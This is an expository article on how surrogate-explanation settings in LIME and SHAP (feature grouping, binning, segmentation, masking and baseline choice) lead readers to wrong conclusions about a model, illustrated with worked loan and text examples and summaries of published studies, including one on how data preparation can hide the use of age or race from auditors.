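# Interpretation bias in feature-attribution explanations: how the choice of surrogate model shapes what users conclude

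## Surrogate explanations and the meaning of interpretation bias

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each input to a predictive model, meant to measure how much each input contributed to one prediction. Developers use them to explain models too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees. The practice is common in finance. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms reported already using AI. Of those, 81% used some method to explain it, according to a law firm's summary, Stephenson Harwood's *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*. The most popular methods were general rankings of features and Shapley values, which are discussed below.

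In a hypothetical example, a bank's model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimate exceeds 0.45. One applicant's estimate is 0.80. The refusal letter includes a chart with two bars, 0.40 for debt and 0.30 for income, both pointing towards default. From this chart, the applicant might conclude that the model gives debt more weight than income, or that an ordinary income would, or would not, have secured the loan.

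The bank's model returns only one number per application. A second program produced the chart by sending the model altered versions of the application, collecting the outputs and fitting a simple formula to them. The bars in the chart are the formula's coefficients. The bank's model is the target model, the one whose prediction needs explaining. The formula is a surrogate, a simpler model that people read in place of the target model. A local surrogate approximates the target model around one input, while a global surrogate approximates it over all the data.

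### How LIME arrives at its scores

The best-known local surrogate method is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for classifiers of any kind. LIME needs no access to the inside of the target model, only the ability to query it. Its objective is

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

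$f$ is the target model, $x$ the input under explanation and $g$ a candidate surrogate from a family $G$. Each altered input is represented both as $z$, in the format the target model accepts, and as $z'$, a string of ones and zeros recording which parts of $x$ it keeps. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ sums the squared differences between the two models' outputs, weighted by $\pi_x(z)$ so that differences near $x$ count more. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ rises with the surrogate's complexity. According to Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME*, in practice the software minimises only the loss, and the user fixes the complexity beforehand by choosing how many features the surrogate may contain.

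The procedure has six steps, and somebody has to choose a setting at each.

1. Choose the units that will receive scores. Together they form the interpretable representation. In a text they are usually words, in an image patches of similar neighbouring pixels, in a table ranges of values. The setting is the choice of units, and it limits everything after it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro": the presence or absence of any patch cannot explain that prediction.

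2. Draw altered inputs. LIME picks at random how many units to keep and which ones, then turns the resulting string back into a text, an image or a table row. The settings are the perturbation distribution, the number of draws and whatever takes the place of a missing unit, such as a grey patch. For tables the software works somewhat differently, as Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, describe. It divides each column into quantile bins, picks a bin for each column independently, draws a value inside that bin from a truncated normal distribution, and records a one if the explained value lies in the same bin.

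3. Query the target model on every altered input. The setting is the output to record: which class, and whether to keep its probability or only the decision. Keeping only the decision discards a good deal. With the usual cut-off of one half, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 turn into the same label, as Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, notes.

4. Weight the altered inputs by proximity. An altered input at distance $D$ from $x$ gets the weight $e^{-(D/\sigma)^2}$, so a larger kernel width $\sigma$ lets distant inputs count for more. The settings are the way of measuring distance and the width, and a change of width alone can reverse the sign of a score.

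5. Fit the surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models with at most $K$ non-zero coefficients. They selected the $K$ features with Lasso, a regression method that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then estimated the coefficients by least squares. The settings are $K$ and the form of the surrogate, which in some later variants is a tree or a set of rules.

6. Report the coefficients, usually as bars. The settings are how many bars to draw and how to mark their direction.

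In the loan case the units are the two columns, income and debt. A one keeps the applicant's figure and a zero replaces it with an ordinary one, say the median among the bank's customers. Suppose that each of the four possible combinations enters the fit once and that the weight halves with every figure replaced. (The kernel formula gives exactly this when $D$ is the Euclidean distance between the strings and $\sigma^2=1/\ln 2$.)

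| Income | Debt | Target model | Weight | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| applicant's | applicant's | 0.80 | 1 | 0.767 |
| applicant's | ordinary | 0.30 | 1/2 | 0.367 |
| ordinary | applicant's | 0.40 | 1/2 | 0.467 |
| ordinary | ordinary | 0.20 | 1/4 | 0.067 |

Weighted least squares gives a surrogate with an intercept of 0.067 and coefficients of 0.30 for income and 0.40 for debt, which the letter shows as bars. The surrogate's estimate differs from the target model's at all four points. In the target model, the applicant's income alone raises the estimate by 0.10 and the debt alone by 0.20, but the two together raise it by 0.60. A linear formula has no term for the extra 0.30, so the fit adds 0.20 to each coefficient and compensates with an intercept far below the target model's baseline estimate.

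Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) complain in *bLIMEy* ("build LIME yourself") that people often mistake LIME for the whole family of surrogate explainers. They divide each explainer into three interchangeable modules: the interpretable representation (step 1 above), data sampling, which includes the queries (steps 2 and 3), and explanation generation (steps 4 to 6).

The choice made for one module limits the choices for the others. When LIME explains a prediction on tabular data, it samples bins first and then draws a random number within each bin, because a bin specifies only a range. This extra draw is one reason two runs can differ. A practitioner can avoid it by sampling ordinary rows first and binning them afterwards, but then the sampler itself must keep the rows close to the explained input. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's many descendants, sorts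 them by the step they modify. In the teaching materials *What and How of Machine Learning Transparency* (2022), Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues call such tools diagnostic instruments, which become explainers only once their users understand their properties and know how to interpret the output.

*bLIMEy* also explains what a LIME score means for tabular data. If the explained row has a value of 4 in a column and the bin runs from 2 to 7, the score describes whether being between 2 and 7, rather than outside that range, pushes this particular classification up or down. It doesn't describe the effect of having a 4 rather than a 5.

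### Shapley values and SHAP

The other widely used kind of score, the Shapley value, comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time.

Two features allow two orders. Start from the ordinary customer at 0.20. If the applicant's income comes in first, the estimate rises to 0.30, a change of 0.10, and the debt then lifts it to 0.80, a change of 0.50. If the debt comes in first, it lifts the estimate to 0.40, a change of 0.20, and the income adds the remaining 0.40. The Shapley value of income is therefore (0.10 + 0.40)/2 = 0.25 and that of debt (0.50 + 0.20)/2 = 0.35. They sum to 0.60, exactly the distance from 0.20 to 0.80. For a set $F$ of $M$ features, with $v(S)$ the output when only the features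 in $S$ are present, the general formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the explanation tool SHAP on Shapley values. They observed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction with a linear function of binary variables. They proved that, within this class, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency together. Local accuracy means that the scores and the starting value add up to the prediction. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input scores zero. Consistency means that if the target model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same regardless of the other features, its score does not decrease.

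Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP computes Shapley values by running LIME's regression with different weights. These weights are infinite for the strings of all ones and all zeros, so the surrogate must match the target model at both. On the four loan inputs, this gives values of 0.25 and 0.35. The halving weights gave 0.30 and 0.40, and their surrogate returns 0.767 for the applicant, which breaks local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee call LIME's choices of loss, weights and penalty heuristic, and present their own as the way to avoid guessing.

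The uniqueness proof settles less than it may seem to, because it applies only after somebody has decided which units to score and what it means for one to be absent. In the loan case, "absent" meant "at the median". Another baseline would change three of the four numbers in the table and could change both scores. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of several families of method, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every feature-attribution method rests on assumptions, and that for Shapley-based scores the most consequential assumption is often the definition of $v$. Some researchers also disagree over whether SHAP involves a surrogate. Lundberg and Lee treat every explanation as a model in its own right, while Ghalebikesabi and colleagues prefer to read a Shapley score directly as an expected change in the output. Kernel SHAP fits a surrogate on either view.

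### Artefacts and interpretation bias

LIME gave debt 0.40 and SHAP gave it 0.35, from the same four outputs of the same target model. The difference is an artefact, meaning that it comes from the explainer's settings and not from the target model. More queries would not remove it. The four outputs show that low income and high debt together add 0.30 beyond their separate effects, but not how to divide that 0.30 between income and debt. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue more generally that explaining a finished model from outside is an underdetermined task, and that someone refused a loan cannot expect an algorithmic explanation to uncover the true reason.

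An artefact need not mislead readers, because those who know how the tool divides a joint effect can allow for it. But artefacts, or habits of reading, can also lead readers to wrong conclusions about what the target model does. "Interpretation bias" is a natural name for this, though the phrase has no settled definition in the literature on explanation.

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "interpretation bias" to mean the misinterpretation of an algorithm's output by a user or a larger system. They trace it to a mismatch between the information the algorithm produces and the information the user needs. In their example, analysts read regression coefficients as causal strengths, although a regression that predicts a cause from its effect will typically give the effect a non-zero coefficient. A glossary from NIST, the US standards institute, attributes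 interpretation bias to users' own internalised biases and views. Psychologists use the term differently. Mayr, Salemink and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretation biases in child and youth depression*, use it for the tendency to interpret emotionally ambiguous information negatively.

From here on, interpretation bias means a systematic gap between what readers conclude about the target model and what the model does, caused by the explainer's settings and the way its output is read. This definition is closest to that of Danks and London, who also use "bias" in the older, neutral sense of deviation from a standard. The standard here is the target model's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct. If the bank's model is unfair to some group, an explanation that leads readers to see the unfairness is unbiased in this sense. As Burger remarks, a surrogate may faithfully reproduce the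 target model's errors. An occasional mistake by one inattentive reader does not count as interpretation bias, because it is not systematic.

### Three causes of a wrong conclusion

Suppose the applicant concludes that an ordinary income would not have secured the loan. This is wrong, because the table shows that with an ordinary income and the same debt, the model returns 0.40, which is under the limit of 0.45, and the bank lends. The mistake can have quite different causes, each with its own remedy.

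A user's wrong conclusion may come from a poor approximation. An adviser who understands LIME's surrogate perfectly sets income to ordinary and computes 0.067 + 0.40 = 0.467, which is over the limit. The adviser read the formula correctly, but the formula is wrong at that input. This is a failure of fidelity, the agreement between surrogate and target model on a stated set of inputs. The remedy is technical, either a better fit or at least a published measure of the error. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) recommends checking fidelity first, since developers can do so without involving users.

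SHAP's chart can produce the same mistake with no approximation error. The income bar now shows the exact Shapley value, 0.25. The applicant subtracts it from 0.80, gets 0.55 and again concludes that the bank would have refused. But the Shapley value averages two changes, one of which describes a customer with ordinary debt. The applicant wanted to know what happens when only the income changes and the debt stays the same, and in that case the estimate falls by 0.40. Because the Shapley value is already exact, improving the fit would not correct the mistake, but running the altered application through the target model would.

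Ghalebikesabi and colleagues constructed a clearer case, in which the model's output jumps when the first feature crosses zero and otherwise depends only on the second. With the second feature fixed, SHAP and the tabular version of LIME gave the first feature an attribution of the same absolute size no matter how close its value was to zero. Readers therefore cannot tell from the score whether a slight change in the feature would alter the prediction, though the word "local" suggests they could. A score computed from the model's outputs also does not show whether paying off the debt would make the applicant less likely to default, because that is a causal question about the applicant. Sarpong and Commey list confusing attribution with causal effect among the major sources of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

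Users can also simply misread an explanation. An applicant may look at the longest bar, conclude that debt was the reason for the refusal, and ignore the income bar beside it. The chart doesn't support that conclusion. A better display might prevent the mistake, but a closer fit or a different score would not. People make this kind of mistake even with very simple material. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) reports that a word's length affected how much influence people thought it had, even though the explanation displayed the influence explicitly.

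It is not always clear whether users have misread an explanation or needed information it did not give. In the experiments of *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants saw how strongly a model relied on each feature and inferred whether a feature had counted for or against a particular prediction, which the scores did not show. This could be called a misreading, or it could be that participants wanted the direction of a feature's effect and received only its size. Bove and colleagues, who draw much the same distinction between unfaithful explanations, mismatches with users' needs and biased inferences, expect these failures to overlap and sometimes amplify one another.

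## Grouping inputs into the features that are scored

The first setting of a surrogate explanation is which units to score. The loan example had only two columns, but a real application may have hundreds, a photograph has millions of pixels, and language models read text in fragments of words. Practitioners therefore usually group the raw inputs. If they combine income and debt into one unit called "finances", no later setting can show which of the two mattered more. Even specialists give this choice little attention. Sarpong and Commey organise their survey of attribution methods around five mathematical choices, which do not include the choice of units.

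Grouping can change the ranking of features even when the attributions are exact. Suppose a credit model adds up points from three columns. Compared with an ordinary customer, an applicant gets 3 points for the salary stated on the form, 3 for the salary shown in bank statements and 4 for years in the current job. Because the model is a sum, LIME and SHAP both recover these numbers exactly. The job ranks first in a chart with three bars, but income ranks first, with 6 points, if the chart merges the two salary columns. Both charts are correct, so which feature "matters most" depends on whether the two salary records are counted together. A developer who wanted a sensitive feature to look minor could spread it over several near-identical columns so that each gets a small share.

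### Merging before or after scoring

Whether the practitioner merges the columns first or adds up their scores afterwards makes no difference in an additive model, but it does when features act jointly. One example is a classifier that flags letters about unpaid debts. Like most language models, it reads text that a program called a tokenizer has split into pieces called tokens. Here the tokens for "unpaid debt" are "un", "paid" and "debt". The classifier outputs 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise.

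The output jumps from 0 to 1 when the last of the three tokens is added, whatever their order. Each token is last in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the two pieces of "unpaid" add up to 2/3. If the practitioner first joins those pieces into one word, each of the two words is last in one of the two orders and gets 1/2. "Unpaid" therefore counts for twice as much as "debt" when its pieces are scored separately and the same amount when they are joined, and the classifier's outputs don't determine which grouping is right.

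The value of 1/2 is a grouped Shapley value, which uses the same formula as the ordinary one except that the members of a group always enter together. When an effect appears only if $t$ particular features are all present, the ordinary Shapley value divides it into $t$ equal shares, so adding up the shares of a group that contains $k$ of those features gives $k/t$. If the practitioner merges the features first, each group involved gets an equal share, however many members it has. The two methods agree when every joint effect stays inside one group, but otherwise adding up afterwards gives more credit to groups with many members. For example, a rare word that the tokenizer breaks into five pieces gets five shares of a joint effect, compared with one for a common word that stays whole.

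Merging first avoids this but loses the separate scores within the group. The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, keeps them. It averages only over orders in which the members of a group enter directly one after another. Four of the six orders keep "un" and "paid" together. "Debt" comes last in two of the four and gets 1/2, while "un" and "paid" each come last in one and get 1/4. Within any group, the Owen values add up to the grouped Shapley value. Someone still has to choose the groups, and pairing "paid" with "debt" instead gives a different result.

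| Token | Scored separately | Owen value, "un" with "paid" | Owen value, "paid" with "debt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| un | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| paid | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| debt | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Total for "unpaid" | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The classifier treats all three tokens alike, yet whichever token stands alone comes out on top.

Whole words can also be too small a unit. Suppose a sentiment model returns 1 for "good", −1 for "not good", and 0 for "not" alone or for an empty text. "Good" raises the output by 1 if it enters first and lowers it by 1 if it enters after "not", so its Shapley value is 0, and "not" gets −1. A reader may conclude that the model ignores "good". Scoring the phrase as one unit gives −1 and avoids that mistake. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, recommend multi-word units because separate words lose the information in their order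 and combination. They consider text the easiest kind of data to handle in other respects. A text classifier accepts inputs of any length, so the explainer can delete a word, whereas it has to fill in a missing pixel or table entry.

### What binning does to numbers

LIME loses information about numerical columns twice, first when it sorts the values into bins and again when it codes every bin as zero except the one containing the explained instance. Sokol and Flach point out that even if the bins closely follow the target model's decision boundary, the second step removes that boundary from the surrogate's data wherever it runs between two bins that are both coded as zero.

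Binning can hide a feature's effect entirely. Suppose the bank's estimate depends only on income and is 0.9 for the poorest quarter of customers, 0.5 for the next quarter and 0.3 for the top two quarters. An applicant in the second-poorest quarter asks for an explanation. With quartile bins, LIME's default, the score for income is the difference between 0.5 and the average over the other three quarters, (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5. Income therefore scores zero, even though the model uses only income. If the practitioner splits income at the median instead, the applicant's half averages 0.7 and the upper half 0.3, so income scores 0.4.

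The number of samples in each bin also matters. For example, a model with two binned features might output 1 only when both values lie in the explained row's bins. For simplicity, the surrogate is fitted by ordinary least squares with an intercept and no proximity weights. The four combinations can occur equally often, or with counts of 1, 2, 2 and 4.

| First feature | Second feature | Target model | Surrogate, equal counts | Surrogate, counts 1, 2, 2, 4 |
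|---|---|---|---|---|
| in range | in range | 1 | 3/4 | 5/9 |
| in range | out of range | 0 | 1/4 | 2/9 |
| out of range | in range | 0 | 1/4 | 2/9 |
| out of range | out of range | 0 | −1/4 | −1/9 |
| **Score of each feature** | | | **1/2** | **1/3** |

For the unequal counts, write $a$ for the intercept and $b_1$, $b_2$ for the two scores. The least-squares conditions are

$$9a+3b_1+3b_2=1,\qquad 3a+3b_1+b_2=1,\qquad 3a+b_1+3b_2=1,$$

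and their solution is $b_1=b_2=1/3$ with $a=-1/9$.

These counts come from an illustration in Sokol and Flach (2020), *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, the preprint of the 2024 paper, where each feature has three bins and each of the nine resulting cells holds one sample. With two bins per feature, the same even sampling gives equal counts. Splitting the out-of-range values into two bins therefore lowers both scores from 1/2 to 1/3, though neither the target model nor the explained bin has changed. The scores fall because the first feature affects the output only when the second is in range, which happens in half of the samples with two bins and in a third of them with three. With four bins the score would be 1/4. The length of a bar thus depends partly on how many bins cover the values outside the applicant's range.

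Sokol and Flach derive the general formula for these coefficients and conclude that an explanation can be manipulated through the sample alone. They also construct the opposite case, in which a binning that follows the model's boundary and one that ignores it yield the same scores. They write that samples outside both ranges can affect only the intercept, but these samples leave the scores unchanged only if the surrogate is fitted without an intercept. With an intercept, counts of 1, 2, 2 and 1 give scores of 1/2, and raising only the last count to 4 lowers them to 1/3.

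Sokol and Flach also object to where LIME puts the cuts. Quartiles depend on the distribution of customers' values, not on what the model does with them, and LIME reuses the same cuts for every row it explains. They liken this reuse to cutting up one photograph and applying the outlines to another. They propose instead fitting a decision tree, which splits the data where the outcome changes most, and using its splits to define the bins.

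They compared the two approaches on four public datasets, two for classification (wines and breast tumours) and two for regression (Boston house prices and diabetes progression). They measured how mixed the outcomes were within each cell, then averaged across cells, weighting each cell by its size. For classification they used the Gini impurity, $\sum_c p_c(1-p_c)$, where $p_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the cell. A cell with eight refusals and two approvals scores 0.32, and a cell with ten refusals scores 0. For regression they used the variance within the cell.

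Trees matched the purity of quartile bins with far fewer cells. On the house-price data, a tree fitted to all the data needed 80 cells to exceed the purity that quartile bins reached with 441. On the diabetes data, it needed 224 cells against 428. These comparisons leave out the later step that merges all the other bins into a single zero, which puts the quartile method further behind.

The result is less surprising than it looks, because a decision tree is built to minimise this kind of impurity and the trees were scored on the data they had been fitted to, while the quartiles never used the outcomes. The outcomes were also the true labels from the datasets, not the predictions of a model being explained. The experiment shows that quartiles waste cells, but it does not test whether tree-based bins would lead readers to better conclusions. A cut at an income of 31,870 may fit the model well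 and mean little to an applicant. Sokol and Flach themselves want bins to make sense to readers as well as fit the predictions.

### Categories, and the ranking of age and race

Categorical columns raise a similar problem. Most models need numbers, so developers often replace such a column with one column of zeros and ones for each category, a technique called one-hot encoding. A smoking column becomes "smoker: yes" and "smoker: no". Suppose a model's risk estimate is 0.2 higher for smokers. The model may add 0.2 when "yes" is 1, or start 0.2 higher and subtract 0.2 when "no" is 1, or do half of each. Its predictions for real people are the same in all three cases. But when a smoker's prediction is explained against a non-smoker baseline, the "yes" column scores 0.2, 0 or 0.1 respectively, although the scores of the two columns always add up to 0.2.

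Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, add up one-hot scores for this reason when they measure the importance of race. They mainly studied how far ordinary data preparation can shift a SHAP ranking. Using Virginia records from the American Community Survey, they trained ensembles of decision trees to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 (46,144 records) and whether a person has public health insurance (25,524 records).

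For one person in the income data, age was the most important feature when SHAP received the raw ages. The researchers then sorted ages into 12 bins of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its bin. Age dropped to fifth place, although the model and the explainer were the same. They suggest this happened because an age of 30 may be unusual in the data and so stand out from the background, while "under 50" describes most people and hardly stands out.

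Across the whole dataset, binning moved age by as many as 20 places, but in that experiment the researchers trained a new model for each way of binning. A model that receives only coarse age groups may really rely less on age, in which case a lower score describes that model correctly. The changes count as artefacts only where the model stays fixed.

The researchers did keep it fixed in a further experiment, in which they played a lender who wants to hide the use of age from an auditor. The auditor can query the model but receives the data only after the lender has prepared it. An automated search tried 300 sets of bin boundaries to find those that pushed age furthest down the ranking. The explanations had to match the model's decisions at least as often as they did with equal-width bins. On both datasets, age ranked lower than with raw values in most settings, though the difference shrank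 as the number of bins grew.

The deception creates mismatches that an auditor could notice by comparing each explanation with the model's decision on the original record. With two bins in the income data, the scores added up to the model's actual decision for only 88.6% of people. For the other 11.4%, the explanation accounted for a decision the model had not made. With seven bins, the scores matched the decision for 94.6% of people.

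Race was easier to hide. In the insurance data, putting White and Black people into one category and everyone else into another reduced the importance of race to nearly zero, and the explanations still matched 98% of decisions. An auditor who checked totals would get little warning of this. Hwang and colleagues conclude that audits should cover data preparation as well as the model. An honest lender could cause the same problem, because developers routinely merge small categories into "other".

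### Segments in images

LIME usually divides an image into patches, called superpixels, using an algorithm such as Quickshift or SLIC. Both were designed for photographs, where a change of colour often marks the edge of an object, but on a scanned page it mostly marks the edge of a letter.

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested how this affects explanations. They trained a neural network to recognise types of document, such as invoices and budgets, in a public collection where many pages carry an identification code that reveals the type. Earlier researchers had found that classifiers exploit these codes. Telnoff and colleagues ran LIME on the network twice, once with SLIC segments and once with boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around each piece of text.

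On 15 of the 60 pages checked by hand, the text-box version ranked the code as the most important unit. The SLIC version ranked it in the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. The code is small, and SLIC tends to merge it with the blank paper around it. A user who relied on the SLIC explanations could easily conclude that the network was reading the documents properly.

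To check which version was more accurate, the researchers blacked out units in order of their scores and recorded how fast the network's confidence fell. The area under that curve was 0.031 for text boxes and 0.089 for SLIC (lower is better). When they instead started from a masked page and restored the units in the same order, the area was 0.764 for text boxes and 0.374 for SLIC (higher is better). Both results favour the boxes, but each version was tested with its own units, which differ in size and number.

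Nothing outside the text boxes can receive a score, so an explanation made only of them leaves out any effect of the rest of the page. When the researchers added it as one extra unit, the restoration score dropped from 0.764 to 0.179, and the blacking-out score worsened from 0.031 to 0.359. The network may depend heavily on the layout and background, or a page with a black background may be so unusual that the network's output for it means little.

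Better segments help with photographs too. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) replaced LIME's usual segmentation algorithms with Segment Anything, a large neural network that outlines whole objects. They compared it with four older methods on 100 photographs and adjusted the settings so that all five produced similar numbers of segments. When they removed the segments chosen by the explanation, the classifier's prediction changed for 72 photographs with the new method and for 33 to 44 with the others. Part of this gap may be because the new method's explanations covered somewhat more of the image. The new method did no better than the others in the reverse test, which kept only the chosen segments. The prediction stayed the same for 77 photographs with the new method and for 68 to 79 with the others.

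The researchers also asked 87 people to rate explanations for 20 of the photographs on a scale from 1 to 5. The object outlines averaged 4.16 and the best older method averaged 3.25, so people evidently prefer explanations that highlight whole objects. But a classifier may recognise a dog by the texture of a patch of fur, and an outline of the whole dog would then be too coarse to show this, even if it looked good. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an intuitive explanation may not reflect how the model works, so they also ran the removal tests.

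They repeated everything with three refined versions of LIME, and the choice of version hardly mattered. With Segment Anything, the removal test gave 72 for the original and 74 for each of the others. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, came to a similar conclusion using a different method, which masks random parts of an image. They varied the segmentation, the sampling, the smoothing and the formula for the scores. Segmentation had a significant effect on their measure of quality, while the formula, on which most research concentrates, had little effect.

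### Painting over a segment

By default, LIME covers each "missing" segment of an image with that segment's average colour. This works badly when the segment is already nearly uniform, because a patch of sky painted in its average blue still looks like sky.

In their 2020 preprint, Sokol and Flach measured the effect on 100 photographs from ImageNet. They cut each photograph into between 5 and 40 segments, covered a growing number of them at random, and recorded how much the classifier's confidence in its original answer changed. They tried eight colouring strategies: six fixed colours, a random colour for each segment, and each segment's average colour. The average colour hid clearly less than the other seven, which behaved almost alike, and the difference grew with the number of segments because smaller segments are more uniform.

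In one of their examples, the classifier labelled a photograph of a husky in the snow "Eskimo dog" with 83% confidence. Covering every segment except one in black lowered the confidence to 9%, but covering them in average colours only lowered it to 77%. A drop that small leaves LIME almost nothing to attribute, so its scores for this picture would be of little use in working out what the classifier relies on. The 2024 version repeats the study with eleven strategies and finds the same outcome. Its figures for the husky are 84% for the original photograph, 15% with black and 78% with average colours.

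Sokol and Flach use this result to question a demonstration from the original LIME paper, in which the explanation showed that a classifier used snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. They argue that snow painted in its average colour is still off-white, so LIME could hardly have measured its effect. Their warning is sound, but this problem would make LIME understate the role of snow, and in the demonstration LIME highlighted it. Ribeiro and colleagues had also deliberately trained the classifier on wolves in snow and huskies without it, so there was good reason to believe the explanation. The greater danger is that a model relies on a plain background and the explanation fails to show it.

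A fixed colour is not neutral either. White would hide little in a snowy scene, and blue may suggest water. Sokol and Flach found no fixed colour that was better on average, and they advise testing the choice on the specific images and model. Any baseline has the same problem, for tabular data as well as images.

### What grouping gains and what it hides

Grouping is still useful despite these problems. Few people can take in a chart with 200 bars. Grouping also reduces computation, since an exact Shapley calculation needs the output for 1,048,576 combinations with 20 columns but only 32 with 5 groups. Scores for a few large units also tend to vary less from run to run, because the same number of queries is used to estimate fewer coefficients. When Telnoff and colleagues repeated their runs, the rank correlation between runs was 0.975 for a grid of 16 squares and only 0.615 when they combined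 the text boxes with a grid of 300.

Grouping also partly solves the problem of correlated inputs. If one column holds an applicant's yearly salary and another the monthly salary, replacing only one of them creates an applicant who cannot exist. Treating the two columns as one unit keeps them consistent and stops them from splitting the credit, as in the example with 3, 3 and 4 points. Readers cannot be relied on to merge such columns in their heads, since even data scientists overlook redundant columns.

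A group's score hides the separate effects of the features inside it. If debt raises an applicant's estimate by 0.30 and savings lower it by 0.30, a bar for "finances" shows zero, and the applicant may conclude that money played no part. Splitting groups on demand solves only some of this. The method of Knab and colleagues lets users begin with whole objects, such as a car, then splits the highest-scoring ones into parts, such as doors and windshield, and scores those. A procedure that splits only the highest-scoring groups will not split a group whose members cancel out, because its score is near zero.

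## Simulating the absence of a feature

Once a practitioner has chosen the units to score, the explainer has to replace the units it removes with something, because few models accept an incomplete input. The first loan example used the median customer's figures, but that is only one option.

Explainers simulate a feature's absence in four main ways. In the formulas, $S$ is the set of features that keep the applicant's values $x_S$, $\bar S$ is the set of missing features, and $X$ is a randomly chosen customer.

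| Replacement | Output when only $S$ is present | What stands in for a missing income |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline $x'$ | $f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$ | one chosen figure, such as the median |
| Population draws | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ | the incomes of random customers, with the outputs averaged |
| Conditional draws | $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ | the incomes of customers who have the same debt |
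| Local noise $\varepsilon$ | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, x_{\bar S}+\varepsilon_{\bar S})]$ | the applicant's own income plus a random error |

For population draws, Kernel SHAP takes all the missing values from the same row of a background sample, while other tools draw each column separately or sample evenly from a column's whole range. For local noise, LIME can sample from bins or, as *Green LIME* (2025) describes, from a normal distribution centred on the explained row, with a spread taken from the training data. In any one column, almost a third of the draws from this distribution land more than a standard deviation from the applicant's value, so they are only loosely local.

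### Compared with whom?

Suppose a credit score adds 1 point per unit of income and subtracts 2 per unit of debt. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 scores 20, and the bank refuses the loan.

| Baseline | Income | Debt | Baseline score | Contribution of income | Contribution of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 50 | 8 | 34 | −10 | −4 |
| Average approved applicant | 45 | 2 | 41 | −5 | −16 |

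Each contribution is the feature's weight times the applicant's distance from the baseline. For debt in the second row, that is −2 × (10 − 2) = −16. Because the score is a plain sum, these are exact Shapley values. Yet income is the main reason for the low score in one row and debt in the other. The first row explains why this applicant scores below a typical applicant, and the second explains why the applicant scores below people who got loans. A refused applicant probably wants the second explanation. If the chart doesn't name its baseline, the applicant can't tell which comparison it shows.

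Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that every attribution score is a comparison and that the person asking for the explanation should choose what to compare with. For example, a student who got a B+ wants to know how the essay differed from those that got an A−, not from all the essays. They tested this on a loan-default model that gave a high-income borrower a score of 0.28, which meant refusal. Compared with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants only, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts contributed most in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11, so the choice of comparison group changed the list of reasons in this case but not the main reason.

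A baseline can also rule out certain reasons. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) suggests giving the baseline the applicant's own values for anything the applicant cannot change. Age then contributes exactly zero, and the chart lists only things the applicant could change. That may make good advice, but it would be a bad way to check whether the bank discriminates by age. Which comparison a lender owes a refused applicant is partly a legal question.

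Averaging over many baselines instead of choosing one can hide large differences between their results. Merrick and Taly proved that a Shapley value computed with draws from a population equals the average of the Shapley values against each single row of that population. One of their models predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a certain hour, and the hour of the day contributed only 3 rentals on average. Against individual hours in the data, however, the hour of the day had the largest score of the five features in over 60% of comparisons. Its large positive and negative scores cancelled out in the average. With a sample of only 100 comparison hours, the average was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists this sampling among the reasons repeated runs can give different explanations.

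The choice of population also matters. Another of Merrick and Taly's models estimated whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They explained its low estimate for someone who, like over 90% of the people in the data, had no capital gains. Capital gains contributed −0.03 when they drew comparison values from the population and −0.79 when they drew evenly from the column's whole range. The second contribution was so much stronger because even draws were almost never zero, so nearly every comparison was with someone who had capital gains.

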